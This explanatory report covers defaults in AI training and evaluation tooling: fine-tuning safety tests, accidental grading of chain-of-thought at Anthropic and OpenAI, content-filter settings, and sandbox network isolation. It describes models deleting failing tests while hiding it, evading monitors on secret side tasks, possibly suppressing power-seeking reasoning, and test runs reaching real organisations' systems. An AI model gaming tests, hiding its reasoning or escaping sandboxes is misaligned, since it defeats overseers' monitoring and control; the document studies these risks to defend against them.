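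The amount of safety training also matters. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that a fixed weighting fails to balance safety against the task, and attributes this to a conflict between the updates that improve each. *AsFT* (2025) reports that two methods based on safety examples worked well only within a narrow range of learning rates. The paper promotes a rival method, but its result fits the general pattern that a default for one setting depends on the others. A library that adds safety examples but leaves the learning rate entirely to the user may protect fewer people than it seems to.

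A penalty for moving away from the original model requires a coefficient but no extra data. With LoRA it also needs little extra memory, because the program can switch off LoRA's added weights to get the original model's predictions. Kaczér and colleagues call the training overhead negligible, but the program has to run the model an extra time on each batch, which by the usual rule of thumb adds about a third to the computation.

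A penalty's effect depends heavily on what it constrains. The KL penalty on predictions reduced emergent misalignment by more than 90%, while a penalty on changes in the model's internal activity had almost no effect at the strength Kaczér and colleagues chose. Kim and colleagues found that a standard penalty on changes in the weights lowered harmful answers on Dolly only from 16.0% to 14.4% and made the model noticeably less useful. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) proposes a restraint that adapts during fine-tuning, so developers might not have to choose one fixed coefficient.

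The KL penalty is a poor default for a general library because the library's developers can't know how much a user's task should change the model's original behaviour. It might still be a reasonable default for a narrow service, such as one that only adapts the tone of customer replies.

### Testing before and after

Training software could automatically test the model with the same questions before and after fine-tuning, then warn the developer or refuse to mark the model as ready if the answers have become worse. The test doesn't require predicting the effects of training, and it can't harm the task because it doesn't change what the model learns. It also doesn't repair anything, so the developer still has to decide what to do about a bad result.

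A test like Qi and colleagues' adds little computation to fine-tuning. It requires 660 answers, 330 before training and 330 after, while the Alpaca dataset has about 50,000 training examples. The program also needs a judge model to score the answers. A hosted service can run its own, but a library that runs locally would have to download one or send the answers to an outside company, which a clinic might not allow.

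A test of this size would easily catch the losses that Qi and colleagues reported. After training on Alpaca, Llama 2 went from about 1 harmful answer in 330 to 53 in 330. A rise from 5% to 6% would amount to three answers, too few to distinguish from chance. The test would therefore need a threshold that ignores small changes, or it would give false alarms and developers would soon turn it off.

A model's average safety score can also stay the same after fine-tuning even though some of its answers have become less safe. For example, the model might start refusing ten requests about weapons that it used to answer, and start answering ten about fraud that it used to refuse. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) argues that fine-tuning should limit how often safety gets worse on individual prompts instead of controlling the average. A before-and-after test can apply the same idea by counting the prompts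 where the answer got worse. This would be useful because Qi and colleagues found that safety deteriorated more in some categories, including malware and fraud, than in others.

A test made only of harmful requests would largely miss emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code typically continued to refuse explicit harmful requests but gave malicious answers to innocent ones. The test therefore needs ordinary questions too. Asking their eight questions ten times each would produce about 16 misaligned answers from a model like their GPT-4o, but only about three from Qwen2.5-7B, which gave misaligned answers 4% of the time after training on the insecure code. The chance of seeing none from Qwen2.5-7B would be roughly 4%.

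Some models that had seemed unaffected showed misalignment when asked to format their answers as Python code. A fixed list of test questions could miss this, but a training library has the user's data and could put some of its test questions in the same format as that data.

These measurements are also uncertain because, as *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) points out, researchers usually run each experiment once and different AI judges may disagree about the same answer. An automatic test could at least use the same judge and settings both times, which a developer testing by hand may forget to do.

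### Hosted services and local libraries

A company that hosts fine-tuning can make safeguards compulsory. It can choose a safe learning rate, add its own safety examples to every run, and withhold a model that fails a safety test. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service in 2023, they could change only one training setting, the number of passes through the data. OpenAI was already screening customers' training data at the time, but a filter for harmful content can't help when harmless data weakens a model's safety training.

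Providers also have a reason to hold back on safeguards, as did the makers who shipped weak login defaults. Customers will notice a drop in accuracy on their own task sooner than a loss of refusals. A before-and-after test avoids most of this conflict because it does not change the training, though a customer whose model fails may still object. Some will have good reason to, such as those training a model to recognise fraudulent messages, if the test counts their examples as harmful.

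A library that runs on the user's own computer can't enforce anything. Qi and colleagues suggested that model licences could require safety checks before anyone releases a fine-tuned version, but they expected this to be hard to enforce. They also suggested that open-source developers build trainers that mix in safety data by default. This default could achieve most of what a compulsory rule would for a rushed developer.

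Specialised tools already exist, such as the library that *SafeTune* (2026) presents for auditing and repairing the safety of fine-tuned models. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration* suggests that fine-tuning shifts safe behaviour to less influential parts of the model instead of erasing it, so such repairs may be feasible. But developers have to suspect a problem before they install a separate tool. A test inside a general library such as TRL, switched on by default, would also reach developers who had never heard of the problem.

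The library could save the test result in a file in the same folder as the model. If the developer had skipped the test, the file would record that, much as the keyword "unsafe" marks a block of Rust code for a reviewer. A colleague about to put the model on the clinic's website could then see that nobody had tested it.

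## Chains of thought shown to graders by mistake

A developer can't determine whether a model's chain of thought is still worth reading by testing its answers before and after training. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that they had accidentally given some of their graders access to models' reasoning during reinforcement learning. Both companies employ specialists in this problem and still made the mistake, so a small team using a free training library could easily make it too.

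### What happens when a grader reads the reasoning

Developers want to preserve monitorability because a model's reasoning often reveals things that its answer doesn't. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations in which one model, the monitor, tries to work out what another model did. In some, researchers change something in the other model's situation, such as adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell why its behaviour changed. In others, the monitor has to identify the steps the model took to solve a problem, or whether it cheated on a programming task. In almost every setting, monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than those that saw only actions and answers. They still made mistakes, and did very badly on a test of whether a model was reasoning about how to please the user.

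OpenAI thinks the chain of thought is informative partly because nobody penalizes the model for what it writes there. Training rewards the answer, so it reinforces whatever reasoning helps the model reach a good answer.

Suppose the code-repair model makes eight attempts at a task and deletes the failing tests every time. In four attempts, its chain of thought mentions the plan. A grader shown only the test results gives all eight a score of 1, so under GRPO the model learns nothing from the task. A grader also shown the reasoning may give 0 to the four attempts that mention the plan. Their advantage is then about −1, while that of the other four is about 1, so training makes the model more likely to delete the tests without mentioning it.

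If some attempts had repaired the code honestly, they would also have scored 1, and training would have favoured honest repairs and silent cheating equally. A developer might show the reasoning to the grader to catch cheating. This would probably work at first, and the model would admit to cheating in fewer attempts. But she couldn't easily tell how much of that drop was due to less cheating.

### Anthropic's 8%

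Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (7 April 2026), which assesses the risks of its model Claude Mythos Preview, discloses a technical error in some training environments (sets of tasks with their graders). The error exposed the chain of thought to the graders in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes, each of which is one attempt at a task. It affected operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and mathematics environments.

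In some cases the grader was a preference model, which is trained to predict which responses people would like. A program that checks the number in a spreadsheet cell would probably ignore any extra text, but a preference model judges everything it is given, so it seems more likely to mark down reasoning that reads badly.

Anthropic doesn't say how long the error went unnoticed. It had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it persisted through the training of at least three models.

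Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. One result gives some reason for concern. In the SHADE-Arena test, a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Among attempts with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic describes this as a modest but notable change in the model's ability to control its reasoning text. But Mythos Preview is also much more capable than earlier models, which might explain the increase, and a similar test showed no clear change. Comparing it with Opus 4.6 can't isolate the effect of the error because the error affected both models.

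In a more reassuring test, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well. This suggests that its wording didn't carry hidden information. The model could still have learned to leave things out of its reasoning, which a paraphrase wouldn't reveal.

The AI safety research group Redwood Research lists two earlier cases in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" means chain of thought). A separate fault had shown graders the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of its training. Graders had also seen the reasoning of an older model, Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic hadn't been clear internally about whether it wanted to avoid this. Redwood Research argues that the small fault in Opus 4.6 should have led Anthropic to change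 its process, which might have prevented the larger one in Mythos Preview.

That criticism seems fair, though Redwood Research also points out that Anthropic doesn't currently rely much on the chain of thought when it argues that its models are safe. Anthropic writes that reading a model's reasoning is not generally a reliable way to detect whether the model is attempting something harmful. The errors therefore weakened Anthropic's safety case less than they would have weakened the case of a company that depends on monitoring. But if Anthropic wants to rely on the chain of thought for a more dangerous model, it will need to have protected it from such errors in earlier models.

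Nobody outside Anthropic knows why the error happened. Redwood Research "wildly speculate[s]" that many groups were building environments at the same time, any of them could expose the reasoning, and nobody was responsible for checking them all. Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026) reports that Anthropic later admitted to having built environments in the spring faster than it could check them. This gives some support to the first part of Redwood's explanation, but the admission was about faulty tasks and rewards, so it doesn't confirm why the reasoning was exposed.

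### OpenAI's 1.5%

According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI built a system that automatically detects when a grader has access to the chain of thought. The company used it to scan earlier training runs and found that this mistake had affected several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, graders with access to the chain of thought had scored 1.5% of episodes.

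OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had substantial effects. It compared scores from graders with access to the reasoning to scores from graders without it. These agreed about as often as scores from two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. The models' monitorability score also stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on the score, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

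OpenAI also ran experiments to see how much pressure it takes to change a chain of thought, for example to make it sound more confident. The amounts of training it tried weren't enough to change the properties it examined. All but one of the experiments affected more samples than the accident had in any released model.

The reviewer at Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI, and wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying these models. His remaining doubts are about small effects. Two graders with slightly different prompts might disagree 3% of the time, so the comparison could miss a grader that the reasoning influenced in 1% of cases. Even an influence that small might matter over enough training. He guesses that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens, in which case 1% of the affected 1.5% would still be 1.5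 billion tokens.

He also describes how the monitorability score could stay the same while something important disappeared from the chain of thought. Suppose the model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader marks down only those. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal and keep reasoning openly about everything else. The review puts these trajectories at 150 in a million of the total, but 0.1% of the 1.5% affected is 15 in a million, so the pressure would be ten times weaker than the review says, though an average score could still miss the change. The reviewer thinks there is perhaps a 3% chance that the exposure made the models suppress something of this kind.

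Even then, the chain of thought would probably reveal an attempt to do something harmful, because the model would have to plan it. The greater loss would be early evidence that the model had bad goals.

The reassurance depends partly on trust in OpenAI. Its staff told the reviewer they thought his example was unlikely but couldn't explain why, and the amount of training is a commercial secret. OpenAI added answers to his most important questions before publishing, but he writes that a reader who suspected the company of selecting favourable evidence should not find the case convincing.

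### How many samples an audit needs

Redwood Research suggests that Anthropic could have caught its larger error by having someone inspect 100 random examples of exactly what the graders received. If a fault affects a fraction f of episodes, the chance that n independent samples all miss it is

```
P(miss) = (1 − f)^n
```

The table applies this to the three faults, using 0.01% for the smallest although the true share was lower.

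| Fault | Share of episodes | Chance that 100 samples miss it | Samples needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 8% | 0.02% | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 22% | 199 |
| Opus 4.6, earlier error | 0.01% | 99% | about 30,000 |

An audit of 100 samples would almost certainly have included examples of the 8% fault and probably of OpenAI's, but it would almost certainly have missed the smallest fault. That fault might still have mattered if it occurred near the end of training, which Redwood Research considers particularly influential. Redwood suggests taking some of the audit's samples from there. If the whole fault had fallen within the last 1% of episodes, it would have affected up to 1% of those episodes, and 100 samples from them would have had up to a 63% chance of including it.

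These figures hold only if the reviewer always recognises the problem in a sample. Xataka reports that some of Anthropic's human reviewers dismissed warnings as false alarms when the problems were real. If a reviewer overlooked exposed reasoning half the time, the chance of missing the 8% fault in 100 samples would rise to about 1.7%, and the chance of missing the 1.5% fault to 47%. The reviewer also has to know that graders aren't supposed to see the reasoning, which may not have been clear to everyone at Anthropic.

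Sampling at least one episode from every environment would work better than sampling episodes at random. If an environment's code always passes the reasoning to its grader, one episode is enough to reveal it. Random sampling tends to miss environments that rarely appear in training. It is also hard to do before a large run, because the team may not yet have a representative set of episodes.

A program can check every episode if the company has saved what its graders received. Anthropic later ran a similar search for tests in which Claude had unintended access to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out a set in which Claude also had access. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that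 were flagged. Searching a grader's input for a copy of the model's reasoning should be easier, because the program can be given the exact text to look for. Like Anthropic's first search, though, it would miss any problems in records it didn't cover.

Auditing past training, whether by sampling or scanning, also comes too late for a model that has already learned from the exposed episodes. OpenAI's scan found the faults, but only after the affected runs.

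### Changing the reasoning to see if the score changes

Redwood Research describes another test that a program can run on many episodes. The program takes a finished attempt, changes only the chain of thought, and sends both versions to the grader. If the grader can't see the reasoning, the two scores should be the same. Some graders' scores vary slightly between runs, so the program would have to get several scores for each version and look for a difference larger than that variation.

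A developer can run this test on a new environment before any training, using attempts from an older model. The test doesn't require access to the grader's code, which is useful when another team or a supplier wrote it.

Changing the reasoning and checking whether the score changes can fail to reveal access if the grader rarely reacts to the reasoning. This seems to have been true of OpenAI's affected graders, whose access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores, so a test that made small changes might well have missed the problem. The developer could make more extreme changes, such as inserting a confession of cheating or an instruction to give the attempt zero. She could also insert a random string, such as `7f3k-92qx`, and search the grader's input for it. Finding the string would show that the grader had access, whether or not it reacted. The string might not survive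 if another program summarised the reasoning first, so the two versions of the test complement each other.

Redwood Research estimates that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken someone a few hours, and that a process to catch most faulty environments before training should have taken a couple of person-weeks. Both estimates come from the same speculative appendix as its explanation of the cause, and people outside a company often underestimate such work. Even ten times as much work would cost little compared with training a frontier model.

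### A grader that never receives the reasoning

Sampling and altered reasoning both find a mistake after someone has made it. A training library could instead make the mistake difficult, in the way Google's safe types keep untrusted text off a web page. In a hypothetical library, a developer would write this:

```python
def grade(answer):                 # answer holds only the final answer
    return run_tests(answer.code)

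train(model, tasks, grader=grade)
```

The library separates the model's output into reasoning and answer before it calls the grader. The object it passes on doesn't contain the reasoning, so the developer can't use it by accident, and she doesn't need to know why it would matter. If she has a reason to use it, she has to say so:

```python
train(model, tasks, grader=grade_everything,
      dangerously_show_reasoning_to_grader=True)
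```

Anthropic could have run a text search for this option instead of looking through hundreds of samples, provided that all the teams had to use the same library and had no other way to read the raw output.

The separation of reasoning from answer has to fail safely. A model usually writes both as one stream of text, with a marker between them. If it reaches its length limit before writing the marker, a carelessly written program may treat the whole text as the answer and send it to the grader. The library should instead treat the text as reasoning and send the grader an empty answer. The attempt will probably score badly, which is reasonable because the model didn't give an answer.

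Reasoning is harder to keep from graders in computer-use tasks because the graders may need a record of everything the model did. The reasoning is scattered between the clicks and commands in that record, and it may also be in a log file or a note the model saved. This may partly explain why graphical interfaces were among the areas affected at Anthropic, though the company hasn't said so. A library can remove text it can identify as reasoning, but a developer would still need the random-string test to find copies that reached the grader another way.

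Some developers have good reasons to use the option. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a training stage that has to use the chain of thought, because it rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made harder to monitor, one of them by training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. This result suggests that some of the damage from an accident may also be repairable, although in these experiments the researchers had caused the damage themselves and understood it.

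A more ordinary reason to show a grader the chain of thought is to discourage repetition in long reasoning. The library could instead offer a ready-made penalty that counts repeated phrases without passing the text to the developer's grader, so that developers would use the option rarely enough for each use to be noticed. The penalty would still put some pressure on the reasoning, but it couldn't penalise the model for admitting that it cheated unless the model repeated the admission.

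The interface wouldn't prevent two other causes of damage to the chain of thought, which Redwood Research thinks could easily matter more than OpenAI's accident. One is spillover, in which a model that learns to write presentable answers starts to write presentable reasoning too. The other is inheritance, in which new models pick up the problem because companies train them partly on the output of old ones. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview learned early in its training from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, and that the first models in that line had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic also used filters that could read the chain of thought to select some of its fine-tuning data, and a restriction on graders wouldn't cover those filters.

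For a rushed developer who uses a general training library, the interface is still the best of the three remedies, because it works without her doing anything and takes almost no computing time. A large company would also need the other two, to check that none of its many teams have bypassed it.

### What the companies have said since

OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning on 29 September 2026. Under them, automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, lists "Prevent training on chain-of-thought" among the headings of OpenAI's post. The guidelines are part of a plan for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a training run is safe enough to start. OpenAI calls such cases an "aspirational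 north star", so the guideline on graders is better evidence of what the company now considers good practice than of what it always does.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, another guideline is that a company should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading other models, so that it can undo the effects.

OpenAI has also become less optimistic about monitorability. In March, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported on a study that tested whether models can follow instructions about their chain of thought, such as keeping the word "chromosome" out of it while answering a genetics question. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. The model therefore probably couldn't hide its reasoning on purpose, though it could learn in training to omit things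 without having such control. The study also found that reinforcement learning made models worse at controlling their reasoning.

The evidence was less reassuring by November. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase this control, and that models with better basic training can do more without writing any reasoning. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and his colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor as they get more intelligent, yet they call monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases. If they are right, keeping graders from seeing the reasoning will slow the loss of monitorability but not prevent it.

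OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company now evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also proposed criteria, focused on monitorability, that companies must meet before their models pass a first capability threshold.

Anthropic's later statements mainly concern its training environments in general. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026) reports that in April the company paused changes for about a month to the environments it was using and reviewed them all. More than 10% had a problem, such as a broken task, a misconfiguration or an opportunity for reward hacking. The article doesn't mention exposed reasoning, but this kind of review could have found it. In its April update, Anthropic had already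 conceded that its errors in training, monitoring and security reflected a standard of rigour that would not be enough for more capable models.

Outsiders may soon be able to check some of OpenAI's claims. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that the company signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers, and whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. Unlike the reviewer at Redwood Research, Apollo will have access to relevant training data and to records of changes made during training. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable.

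## Content filters and test environments that depend on a setting

A trained model usually runs inside other software that limits the harm it can do. A company with a public chatbot may run a separate content filter on the messages going in and out. Researchers testing whether a model can break into computers run it in a sandbox that is supposed to keep it from reaching machines outside the test. One setting can disable either protection. Because the model itself doesn't change, testing its answers before and after wouldn't reveal the loss.

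### Opposite defaults at Microsoft and Google

Suppose the clinic builds its appointment assistant on a model that Microsoft hosts. Microsoft applies a default set of filters, which it calls guardrails, to every model it sells through its Azure cloud service, except audio models such as Whisper. The filters check prompts and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, among other risks. The developer can choose how severe the content must be before a filter reacts, but to turn one off she must submit a form and get Microsoft's approval. In an older version of the documentation, Microsoft accepted applications only from "managed customers" and stated that nobody could currently become one.

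Google does the opposite in the Gemini API, the service through which developers use its models. *Safety settings* describes five adjustable filters, for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and attempts to bypass the filters. All five are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. A developer can turn them on in each request without asking anyone. Google always blocks a few "core harms", such as content that endangers children, whatever settings the developer chooses.

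Google's filters used to block, by default, anything with a medium or high probability of being harmful, in every category. Then Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick (2024), in *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits*, announced that two new models would come with the filters off "so that developers can determine the configuration best suited for their use case". A developer who had never set a threshold would therefore have lost the filters when she changed the model's name in her code, much as TRL's users lost the KL penalty by upgrading.

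Google now justifies the default by citing the models' "inherent safety". This argument is reasonable, because a filter adds less protection when the model itself refuses harmful requests. But Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick also reported that the new models refused less often, so Google relaxed both layers in one release. The argument is also weaker for fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning even on harmless examples can weaken refusals, while a filter that runs outside the model would still work.

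The change also removed some information. According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, which covers the same models on Google's platform for businesses, a filter that is off returns no metadata. The clinic's developer therefore can't count how many answers the filter would have flagged, a number that would help her decide whether she needs the filter.

Azure's filters are secure by default under CISA's definition. Gemini's meet the definition only if the model's own refusals count as the protection. Neither company's guide to its settings gives figures that could settle how much this matters, such as the share of harmful answers that get past the model with the filters on and off, or the share of developers who change the default.

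### Settings that are easy to get backwards

A content filter can be on and still catch much less than its owner thinks. A table in Microsoft's guide describes three filter thresholds. "Low" flags content of low severity and above, and "High" flags only the most severe content, so Low should be the strictest. But the same table labels Low "Least restrictive" and High "Most restrictive". A developer who wants the strongest protection and trusts the labels will choose High, which by the description gives the weakest.

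The guide's troubleshooting advice makes this worse. It lists an overly restrictive severity level, such as "High blocking", as a possible cause when the filter blocks legitimate content. A developer who then moves from High to Low will probably see even more harmless messages blocked, and may conclude that the filter is useless. Amazon's developers similarly misread cURL's VERIFYHOST setting, though cURL's manual was right. Google's names for its thresholds, "Block few", "Block some" and "Block most", are much harder to misread.

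If the developer assigns a guardrail to her agent, a model that can use tools such as a booking system, it completely replaces the guardrail on the underlying model. She might set strict limits on the model, give the agent a laxer guardrail that she wrote for another project, and assume that the stricter one still applies. She can also include some newer controls in the agent's guardrail that don't yet have any effect on agents.

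### Blocked messages and why developers switch filters off

Content filters make mistakes, and the people who notice them are mostly those with harmless messages. In June 2023, a user analysing survey responses with a model on Azure reported that the service had blocked a text that seemed ordinary, and asked to opt out of filtering altogether (9 Spl, 2023, *Regarding opting out of Azure OpenAI content filtering*). A Microsoft employee replied the same day with a link to the application form.

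This is only one complaint, but its reasoning is probably common. The user argued that the filter was unnecessary because "the prompt is generated by us and not end-users". That was only partly true, since members of the public had presumably written the survey responses in the prompt.

Even a fairly accurate filter annoys people, because when harmful messages are rare, most of the messages it blocks can be harmless. Suppose the clinic's assistant receives 10,000 messages a day, of which 10 are harmful. The filter catches 9 of them and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest, or about 50, so about 85% of the messages it blocks are harmless. The developer will hear from patients who couldn't book an appointment, but probably not from the people whose harmful messages the filter blocked.

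The problem grows with agents. Microsoft offers checks at four points: the user's message, each request the agent sends to a tool, each response from the tool, and the final answer. An agent that uses tools 20 times could go through 42 checks. If each check wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless content, and the errors are independent, about 19% of harmless tasks would fail (1 − 0.995^42). A default that is acceptable for a chatbot may therefore be intolerable for an agent unless the filter is far more accurate. Each check also takes some time, because another model has to read the text, and these delays add up over a long task.

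Blocking isn't always the cautious choice either, as Massacci pointed out about brakes. A patient who mentions self-harm while asking for an appointment needs an answer more urgently than most. If a filter stops her message, the Gemini API returns an error and no content, and a program that doesn't handle the error may show her nothing. A developer who knows this can happen could prepare a reply with an emergency number.

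The thresholds can't fully solve this, because the Gemini API blocks content based on how likely it is to be harmful, regardless of how severe the harm would be. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might have a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", though many people would consider the second more severe. A patient describing how she was hurt could run into the same problem.

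An advantage of Microsoft's approval requirement is that a developer with an angry customer can't remove the filter in one line of code, so she is more likely to adjust the threshold for the category that caused the trouble and keep the rest. She might instead move to a provider with fewer restrictions. It is hard to know which reaction is more common without figures on how many customers apply for approval, leave, or loosen their settings.

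A better first step for most developers would be to have the filter flag messages without blocking them, and to read a few hundred flagged messages before deciding whether to turn on blocking. Azure offers this mode, called "Annotate", for models but not for agents. A library could start every new project in this mode for a test period, then show the developer her results and ask her to choose. This would suit an application that isn't public yet, but it would be a bad default for a public one because a rushed developer might never make the choice.

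### The open network in Anthropic's security tests

Model developers sometimes test a model without the safeguards that customers get, such as content filters, to find out how dangerous it could be. They rely on the sandbox instead. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what happened when the sandbox was also open.

Anthropic hired a company called Irregular to provide some of its test environments. In these tests, a model tries to break into the computers of a fictional organisation. Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, but the machines were online because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. As a result, tests that should have stayed inside the sandbox reached the systems of three real organisations.

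The earliest incident dates from April 2026, and neither company noticed the connection until late July. Anthropic started looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that models had left one of its own test environments. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, identified the three incidents the next day, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

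Anthropic doesn't explain who misunderstood what. It says several measures on either side could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including checking every path to the internet before the tests, watching the logs during them, and reviewing the records more thoroughly afterwards. It says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, and promises more continuous monitoring, better investigation tools and stricter checks on its suppliers. It was also arranging a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Until that review appears, the public account is essentially Anthropic's own, and news reports such as PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) rely on it.

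One attempt to open an outside web page from the test machine would have exposed the mistake, because a misconfigured machine is presumably online in every run, whether or not the model uses the connection. Reading a random sample of the records would hardly have helped, since these incidents involved only six of the 141,006 test runs in Anthropic's first search.

### Network defaults in test frameworks

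Inspect, a free framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), shows how a good default can get lost. Inspect can use Docker, a widely used container program, to run a model's commands in a container, a small computing environment separate from the rest of the machine. According to UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, a developer who provides no configuration gets a container with no network access.

Now suppose she needs to limit the container's memory. She writes a configuration file for Docker Compose, the part of Docker that sets up containers:

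```yaml
services:
  default:
    image: python:3.12-bookworm
    command: tail -f /dev/null   # keeps the container running
    mem_limit: 1gb
```

If a developer supplies her own Docker configuration file, it replaces the one Inspect would have generated, including the line that disables the network. Docker allows internet connections by default, so the sandbox will be online unless she adds `network_mode: none`. Azure's guardrails for agents have the same weakness, because a developer who changes one part of the configuration becomes responsible for all of it.

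Developers who run security tests are among those who most need Inspect's default and are most likely to lose it. A realistic test often has at least two machines, one to attack from and one to attack, and a developer normally describes them in a Compose file. If she includes `network_mode: none`, the machines can't reach each other over the network. Deleting the line fixes that but also connects both to the internet. The right solution is an "internal" network, which links the machines only to each other, but she has to know that it exists. UK AISI's guide explains this clearly, but developers can overlook it, just as they could overlook Python's clear warning about urllib.

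METR's Hawk, a system for running Inspect tests on a cluster of computers, closes this gap. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* explains that a sandbox there has no internet access unless somebody asks for it, even if the developer supplies her own Compose file. The same file can therefore have opposite effects:

| Where the test runs | No configuration file | A Compose file that doesn't mention the network |
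|---|---|---|
| Inspect with Docker | No network | Internet access |
| Hawk on its usual cluster | No internet | No internet |

Hawk also has a "strict" level, at which an individual test can't open the network. Whoever launches the set of tests must name the sites it may reach, and if they have named none, Hawk won't run a test that requests internet access. This leaves the decision to the person responsible for running the test rather than its author, who may have copied a configuration from somewhere. Strict isn't the default unless the system's operator sets it. METR also warns that these protections don't carry over to other sandbox providers, so Docker's rules apply again when a developer runs a test on her own laptop.

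Some providers of sandboxes for AI agents do the opposite. E2B, for example, gives each sandbox internet access unless the developer turns it off. This is convenient for the many people whose ordinary programming work needs downloads, but it means a developer can't assume that a sandbox has no internet access.

### Tests that need some access

A closed network also has drawbacks. A test may need to download software before it starts, and if the download fails, the developer sees an error right away. The problem is less obvious if the model tries to download a tool partway through, can't, and fails the task. The researcher may then underestimate what the model could do with a connection. Anthropic says the field should discuss how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks.

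Harbor, a framework for running AI agents on tasks, reduces the need for compromise by letting developers set network access separately for each stage of a test. Harbor's *Network Policy* describes how a developer can leave the network open during the agent's installation, then close it or restrict it to a few named addresses once the agent starts working. Some sandbox providers can't change network access while a sandbox is running. If a task requires a restriction that the provider isn't listed as supporting, Harbor rejects the task before it starts instead of running it with weaker protection. Azure's agents would be safer if Microsoft handled unsupported guardrail controls the same way.

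A list of permitted sites is weaker than a closed network, because a program can often send data to a permitted site as well as fetch data from it. Hawk's strict level partly addresses this by letting sandboxes download from named sites but not, in most cases, upload to them. METR notes that a program can still send information out in the web addresses it requests, so the restriction is incomplete.

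### Would a closed default have prevented the incidents?

Whether denying network access by default would have prevented Anthropic's three incidents depends on why the machines were online, which Anthropic hasn't published. If nobody at Anthropic or Irregular had set anything, the default would have prevented all three. If somebody at Irregular had opened the network because they thought Anthropic wanted it open, the default would not have prevented the incidents. But the change would have left an explicit line in a configuration file, which Anthropic could have searched for, and Hawk's strict level would have required whoever launched the tests to approve the access.

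According to Anthropic, OpenAI's models got out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw, while Anthropic's used an open path. A closed default can't fix a flaw in the software that enforces it, so developers also need a second barrier and someone watching the logs.

Inspect could protect more of its users without taking away their control, as it already does for files. If a Compose file would let a container write to the developer's own disk, Inspect refuses to run it unless she adds a line containing `unsafe_allow_writable_host_mounts: true`, even if she wrote the file herself. The same rule for the network would stop the memory-limit example above with an error. It would also break existing tests that depend on Docker's default, so the maintainers would probably need to warn users for a while first, as PyTorch's maintainers did.

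Even that would cover only the containers. UK AISI points out that a developer's custom tools run outside the sandbox and may reach the internet regardless of what the Compose file contains, as Inspect's own web search tool does.

Anthropic's mistake also had a second half, which no network default addresses. The instructions to the model stated one thing about the network and the machines did another, because people had set the two separately. A framework could use one setting for both. In a hypothetical version, the developer marks a task as offline, and the framework closes the network, writes the sentence about it into the model's instructions, and runs a check like this before the model starts:

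```python
if task.offline and sandbox.can_reach("https://example.com"):
    raise RuntimeError("This task should be offline, but the sandbox is not")
```

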